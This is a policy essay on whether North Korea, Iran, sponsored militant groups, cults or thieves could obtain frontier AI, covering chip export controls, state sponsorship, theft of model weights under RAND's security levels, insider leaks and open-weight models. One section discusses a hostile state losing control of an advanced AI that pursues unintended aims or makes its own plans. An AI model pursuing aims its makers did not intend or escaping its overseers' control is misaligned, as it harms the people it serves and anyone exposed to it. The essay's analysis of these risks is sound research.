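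DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100, for the Chinese market and sold it there legally until the United States banned those sales in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Chinese developers also have a domestic chip industry and tens of thousands of trained researchers, and until recently they could easily rent chips abroad. They still depend heavily on that access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, would need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it lost foreign chips entirely. North Korea and Iran would start without such access and have no domestic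 chip industry to replace it.

### A fixed target and a moving one

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 61 years after the United States did. The delay hardly reduced the value of its weapons, which deter attack even though other countries have better ones. A frontier AI model loses its value much faster. A government that took until 2036 to match the best model of 2026 would have a model no better than one that anyone could probably have downloaded in 2027.

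North Korea mines its own uranium for nuclear weapons, and a reactor can operate for decades. But North Korea cannot make the advanced chips it would need for AI. These come from a handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan, and it would have to keep importing newer ones to keep up with other AI developers.

In another respect the comparison makes AI look too difficult, because nobody gives away nuclear weapons, whereas a sanctioned state can download open-weight models.

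How far the nuclear precedent applies therefore depends on what the government wants. A system that recognises faces or helps hackers only has to be good enough for the job, and that standard stays fairly stable. North Korea has the patience and talent to build such systems and seems to have built some already. Patience is much less of an advantage in trying to build AGI first, because competitors keep advancing.

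### Whether such a state would lose control of its AI

Some people fear that a hostile government would take fewer precautions than a company and lose control of the AI it built. Such a government would be far behind and might skip testing to save time. Its engineers might also be afraid to report problems, as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists probably were.

Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war could add to the danger because a government under attack has less time and fewer staff. It may put a system into service before anyone understands it, and let it make decisions that officials used to make. They call this the most speculative part of their work and did not try to estimate its probability. They also note that a state under pressure may still prefer weapons that behave predictably.

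Authoritarian governments care a great deal about control, and Fountain of Wisdom reflects this. It has a filter that checks each question before the model sees it, and a notice that forbids political questions and makes users responsible for misuse. These measures control what citizens ask, but they would do little to restrain an advanced system that pursued aims its makers had not intended.

As far as outsiders know, North Korea has kept control of its nuclear weapons for twenty years. That is weak reassurance about AI, because an AI system, unlike a stored warhead, could make plans of its own.

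A state would need a very capable AI system before losing control of it could threaten the world. North Korea and Iran are unlikely to build such a system themselves. If they copied one, carelessness would matter a great deal, and their changes might undo the original developers' safety work. By then, other countries would probably have models at least as capable, which could help them notice and contain the damage.

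### Whether a slowdown would let it catch up

A common objection to slowing AI development is that responsible companies would lose their lead to hostile states. The table of chips gives a way to test this for North Korea. If North Korea had 1,000 V100s and ran them for a year, it could do about 1/360 of the computing used to train Grok 4.

Better training methods could close the gap if the leading developers made no further progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a 360-fold gap would take about eight and a half halvings, or 5.7 years, to close, followed by a year of training. With 10,000 H100s, the gap is only 4.6-fold, and the wait before training falls to about a year and a half. Both gaps are measured against Grok 4, which came out in 2025, so matching the best models of late 2026 would probably take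 longer.

The slowdowns under discussion are much shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and opposes a general pause. In 90 days, better methods would cut a 360-fold gap to about 280-fold. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the usual rate, even though the companies that slowed down do much of the research.

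The objection is stronger for China. A 90-day wait is about as long as the lag Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model, so Chinese companies could catch up if they continued at full speed.

If American companies slowed down while Chinese companies kept publishing their weights, North Korea might benefit without training anything, because it could download a model as good as any on sale in the United States. It would still need enough chips to run the model for many users or agents at once, and export controls would continue to limit its supply. A slowdown that included Chinese developers would remove most of this advantage, since there would be no newer model to download.

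## Small groups with sponsors, stolen models or open models

North Korea and Iran probably cannot train a frontier model, and a small group has even less chance. But a group does not need the chips, staff and money for training if it can get a model that someone else has trained. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 US National Academies report, which concluded that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped them, lost control of its weapons or materials, or collapsed. A violent group might get advanced AI in similar ways, from a sponsor or by theft. It could also download one of the models that some companies publish for anyone to use, an option that would-be nuclear terrorists lack.

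### What Iran gave Hezbollah

In 1982, after Israel invaded Lebanon, Iran sent more than a thousand Revolutionary Guards there to train the Shia militants who became Hezbollah. It has since supplied most of the group's money and much of its arsenal, which outside estimates put at 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles by 2023. In the 2010s, Israeli aircraft kept destroying weapons shipments on their way through Syria. According to Israel, Iran then helped Hezbollah set up workshops in Lebanon to improve the rockets it already had.

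Iran therefore gave Hezbollah skill as well as equipment, but slowly. Kempkey and colleagues note that Iran needed four decades to build its network of armed allies. They suggest that AI could help a state without such a network build one faster, by doing coordination and logistics that now require many trusted people. They are less confident in this idea than in any other in their section on terrorism, because it has no precedent.

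There is no public evidence that Iran has given Hezbollah nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In a 2008 article, Daniel Byman gave three reasons to expect it would not. Hezbollah did well enough with ordinary weapons, Iran had become more cautious about terrorism, and Iranian leaders knew this would bring a severe American response. The first reason is weaker for AI, because AI could help Hezbollah with things it already does.

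### Pakistan and the Mumbai attack

In November 2008, ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai. David Headley, an American, had scouted the city for the group on five long visits. He testified in a Chicago court in 2011 that he had also worked for an officer of the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence agency, who gave him $25,000. Pakistan admitted in 2009 that some of the planning took place on its territory, but it denies that the state took part. It is still disputed how many senior ISI officers knew of the plot.

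Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons ten years earlier, but the gunmen carried small arms and electronics that anyone could buy. The official help Headley described was money, training and advice, which cost little and were easy to deny.

In August 2001, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists discussed nuclear weapons with Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, apparently without their government's approval. The meeting is the closest that Pakistan's nuclear expertise is known to have come to a violent group, and it had no known result. An AI expert who acted alone could do more damage, because a copy of a model is useful without a factory or rare materials.

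### Control and blame

A sponsor wants the group to hurt the sponsor's enemies without drawing it into a war, but the group may not act as the sponsor wishes. Reuters reported in November 2023 that Iran's supreme leader had told the head of Hamas that Iran would not join the war, because Hamas had given no warning of its October attack. Groups can also turn on their sponsors. In December 2003, militants linked to a group that Pakistan had supported tried twice to kill the country's president, Pervez Musharraf.

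A sponsor that supplies rockets has some control over a group, because the group will run out and may not get more if it disobeys. The sponsor would lose this control if it handed over a model's weights, since the group could keep using them, copy them, pass them to allies or use the model against the sponsor. The sponsor's enemies might also get a copy by infiltrating the group. Israel had penetrated Hezbollah so deeply by September 2024 that it killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and much of its senior command within weeks.

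States sometimes give groups some of their best equipment. In 1986 the United States began supplying Afghan insurgents with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which were among its most advanced portable weapons. After the Soviet army left, the CIA spent years trying to buy back the unused missiles. A government could not recover model weights this way, because it would never know how many copies existed.

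A sponsor could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let the group use the model over the internet, as AI companies do with their customers. The sponsor could then monitor the group's requests and cut off its access. But the sponsor's computers would hold a record of everything it had helped with, which would make its involvement hard to deny if the record leaked.

How much sponsors fear blame depends on how often investigators trace attacks. In a 2013 article in *International Security*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined a decade of terrorist attacks. Investigators had identified the perpetrators of 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. Lieber and Press argued that once the perpetrators are known, finding the sponsor is fairly easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and most sponsored groups have only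 one or two sponsors.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. An attack may leave no sign of which model the attackers used, and a sponsor could say that the attackers had downloaded one. But after a mass killing, the victims' government may punish a known sponsor without proof that it supplied the model. A sponsor could most easily deny supplying an open-weight model, and a group can get one of those without a sponsor.

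A state is therefore unlikely to give a group its most powerful AI on purpose. A government that expected to fall anyway might be an exception, because it would have less to lose from being blamed. Iran and North Korea, the two usual examples of hostile sponsors, have shown only modest or adapted models, so the best they could give a group is little better than an open model it could download itself.

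A state sponsor can still remove several obstacles by giving a group a safe building and buying equipment through its own companies. It can also send instructors, as the Islamic State's network did for Boko Haram. This support would help the group adapt a model and run it for many members, but to train a model near the frontier, the group would need a sponsor that could train one itself.

### Skills that travel out of wars

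In an August 2026 paper on smaller wars and AI risk, Kempkey and colleagues describe two ways a violent group can gain abilities from a war. Fighters travel there and learn, or a state arms and trains the group. Both can pass on tacit knowledge that a download lacks, such as how to use equipment under fire and fit it into existing tactics.

Drones are their main example. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared, so the training cannot explain the rise. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the rebel group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. According to the same reporting, this help played a modest part.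 The group had been making drones since 2019.

One study the paper cites found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad later took part in a plot in the West, although plots involving these veterans were more likely to cause deaths.

Kempkey and colleagues have so far found no case in which knowledge of AI passed from a war zone to a violent group, as other skills have. They still judge it "likely or probable" that transfers from war zones will make attempts at catastrophic terrorism succeed more often in the near term, and "highly likely" as AI advances. On the British intelligence scale they use, those phrases mean roughly 55–75% and 80–90%. These are the probabilities that the success rate will rise at all, and the rise could be slight. They assume that such groups will get access to capable AI but don't forecast when.

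States also learn from equipment they capture. The United States copied a captured Iranian drone, and analysts warn that Iran could copy American ones and pass the improvements to Hezbollah and the Houthis in Yemen. As armies put more AI into their weapons, some of that AI may spread in the same way. But the AI in a drone is small and specialised, so a group that obtained it would be no closer to a frontier model.

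### Private backers and cults

A rich individual would have no cities to lose in a war and might share the group's beliefs. Bin Laden is the best-known case, but his fortune was much smaller than many people believed. The US commission on the September 2001 attacks found that he received about $1 million a year from his family from around 1970 to 1994, and that al-Qaida depended on donations. One frontier training run costs about a thousand times that yearly amount.

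Some people could already pay to develop advanced AI. Forbes counted just over 3,000 billionaires in 2025, though $1 billion would be a large part of most of their fortunes. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2025 the company had carried out the largest training run then known. It did this openly, with well-known researchers and billions of dollars from investors. A well-funded new company can therefore reach the frontier in about two years if suppliers and staff cooperate.

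Few experienced researchers would knowingly build a model for terrorists, but they could do so unknowingly if the owner of the ordinary company they worked for secretly gave away a copy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that executives can often override security controls and face weaker checks than other employees. The paper is about secret tampering with AI models, but the same powers would help an executive leak one. Nobody is known to have done this for a violent group, and it would take a very wealthy person who controlled a leading AI company and wanted to help terrorists.

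A cult could use its members' labour in place of some of the money. Aum Shinrikyo kept a computer business after the subway attack, and in 2000 Japanese police found that firms connected with it had written software for about ten government agencies and more than 80 companies. Many of these customers had not known who was doing the work, because other contractors had subcontracted it. Aum never had anything like a leading AI company, but it got its programmers' work into organisations that would not have knowingly hired it. A cult with capable members today would find it easier to place one inside an AI company than to build a rival.

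### Who could steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the best-known scale of protection against theft. The scale has five levels, and each should "likely thwart" a more capable kind of attacker than the level below it, as well as all the weaker ones. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts in security and AI for the report.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
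|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or choosing targets at random | Many individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| 4 | Leading hacking organisations in their standard operations | Many of the world's intelligence agencies |
| 5 | The most capable hacking organisations in their highest-priority operations | The strongest states |

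Level 3 is thus the lowest level at which a company should be able to stop a well-resourced terrorist group. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that both companies are at or just below that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August, Anthropic had reported that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

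The headlines were about Chinese hackers, but a company below level 3 may also be unable to stop attackers in the RAND category that includes terrorists. This does not mean a terrorist group could get past the company's defenses. RAND grouped terrorists with other attackers because defending against them all costs about the same, and it rated the category by its most capable members, which include world-famous criminal hackers.

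Terrorists have a poor record as hackers. In April 2015, a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in the name of the Islamic State, but French investigators came to suspect Russian hackers posing as jihadists. The Islamic State did publish the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials that year, but an outsider, a hacker from Kosovo, had stolen them and given them to the group.

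An insider is a more plausible source. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND also counts one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company shared it with researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief blamed a customer's employee. Both leaks seem to have come from people with permission to use the model, which may be why they do not count as confirmed thefts.

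A group might also get a model from someone else who has stolen it. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals would rather steal a model's weights than tamper with the model, because theft would pay better. A criminal who had stolen the weights might sell them to anyone. States can also lose control of what they steal or make. In 2017 North Korean hackers spread the WannaCry computer worm around the world using a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

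*AI Integrity* also rates terrorists directly, but for tampering with AI systems rather than stealing model weights. Banerjee and Aarne judge terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to attempt tampering and less likely than states to succeed, because these groups have small budgets and minimal to moderate technical skill. They consider states the most likely attackers. The limits on money and skill would apply to theft as well. The rating for attempts is harder to apply to theft, because a group can attempt some crude kinds of tampering without getting inside a company but cannot steal weights that way.

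AI may make the RAND scale out of date by giving weaker attackers better skills. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. Nevo led the RAND work on model weights and helped draw up the scale. AI companies can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, and nobody knows which side will gain more.

### What a thief would gain

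A thief who stole a model's weights would avoid nearly the whole cost of training. According to RAND, the thief would need only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion weights and takes up about a trillion bytes. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold it, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $23,000 a month. Training a frontier model costs roughly $1 billion. Al-Shabaab or Hezbollah could easily afford the rent, and so could many smaller groups.

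Sixteen chips could serve a small organisation, but they could not run the huge teams of AI agents that leading companies use. Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, has the equivalent of nearly 100,000 times as many chips. A thief could also do little in secret with a stolen model's weights if the owner noticed the theft and warned the police and chip rental companies.

### Whether to guard against terrorists first

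Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI companies should first secure their model weights against well-resourced terrorists and against employees who might leak them for ideological reasons. They reason that governments can deter one another by threatening retaliation, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to keep dangerous capabilities away from them.

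They call security against the strongest states "implausible". Achieving it could take years of extreme effort, and companies might have to remove many of their best people. They write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers there could not easily be cleared for secret work. If those researchers left the country, the United States would lose talent to its rivals.

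Hendrycks and colleagues also think that publishing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower. Terrorists could download a published model, while the rival would have reasons to keep it secret. They therefore propose an international agreement not to release the weights of models whose dangerous abilities exceed certain levels.

The weak point in this plan is that a state that steals a model may lose it, give it to a company that publishes something similar, or pass it to a group it sponsors. Security that stops terrorists but not states would then only delay the terrorists. The delay could be long, though, because the state would have the reasons already described for not sharing its best AI. If resources are limited, it makes sense for companies to reach level 3 first, since they have to pass through it to reach levels 4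 and 5.

The case for restricting open models depends on how dangerous they are. Several years of powerful open releases have not led to a terrorist attack on a new scale, which is some evidence that past models were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the best open models of late 2026, because they are much more capable than those of 2024 and terrorists have had only a few months to use them.

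### Open models

Raschka puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best public closed one, and Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap in AI capability with the United States.

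METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much such a lag matters. If the length of software task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is *m* months behind is limited to tasks shorter by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup>. That factor is about 1.8 for a lag of 93 days, 3.5 for six and a half months, and 10 for a year. When the best closed model can do 27 hours of skilled work, one 93 days behind can do about 15. A group with last year's model is at a serious disadvantage against a company or an army with this year's, but it has far more help than any violent group had before.

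Copying between companies helps keep the lag short. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale use of outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train their own models. A violent group would struggle to do the same, because it lacks the staff and computers to train a competitive model on those outputs. But if a company trains a model this way and publishes the weights, the group can use that model for free.

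Open models therefore weaken the capability argument more than sponsors or theft do. A group that uses one doesn't need a sponsor, a spy or a billion dollars, and it leaves hardly any trace. It still needs everything an attack requires outside a computer, and it needs people who can use the model well, which the former members of Boko Haram described as their main shortage.

A group that steals a model also depends on other people for the next one. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's weights from the know-how behind it. The weights are a single file, while the know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. They think a thief who got this know-how could save years of work. But a new training method is of little use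 to a group without the chips to run it, so stealing know-how would help a rival company or a state far more.

A model's weights reveal only a small part of the know-how used to make it. They do not show what data went into training, how the developer prepared it, or which of many experiments failed. A group could train a downloaded model further and make it better at some narrow task, perhaps much better. To produce a successor that was better at nearly everything, the group would have to collect new data, find or learn better methods, and pay for far more computing.

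As long as companies keep publishing open models, the group can replace its model every few months with one that someone else has improved. If companies stopped, the group would still have the last model it downloaded. That model would keep working at the same level while closed models and the defences built with them improved.

AI that does AI research could make it easier for a group that has a model to build a new one. But even if a future open-weight model could design its own successor and do all the engineering, the group would still have to pay for the training run. Repeating the training of Grok 4 on sixteen chips, which are enough to hold a trillion-weight model, would take nearly 3,000 years.
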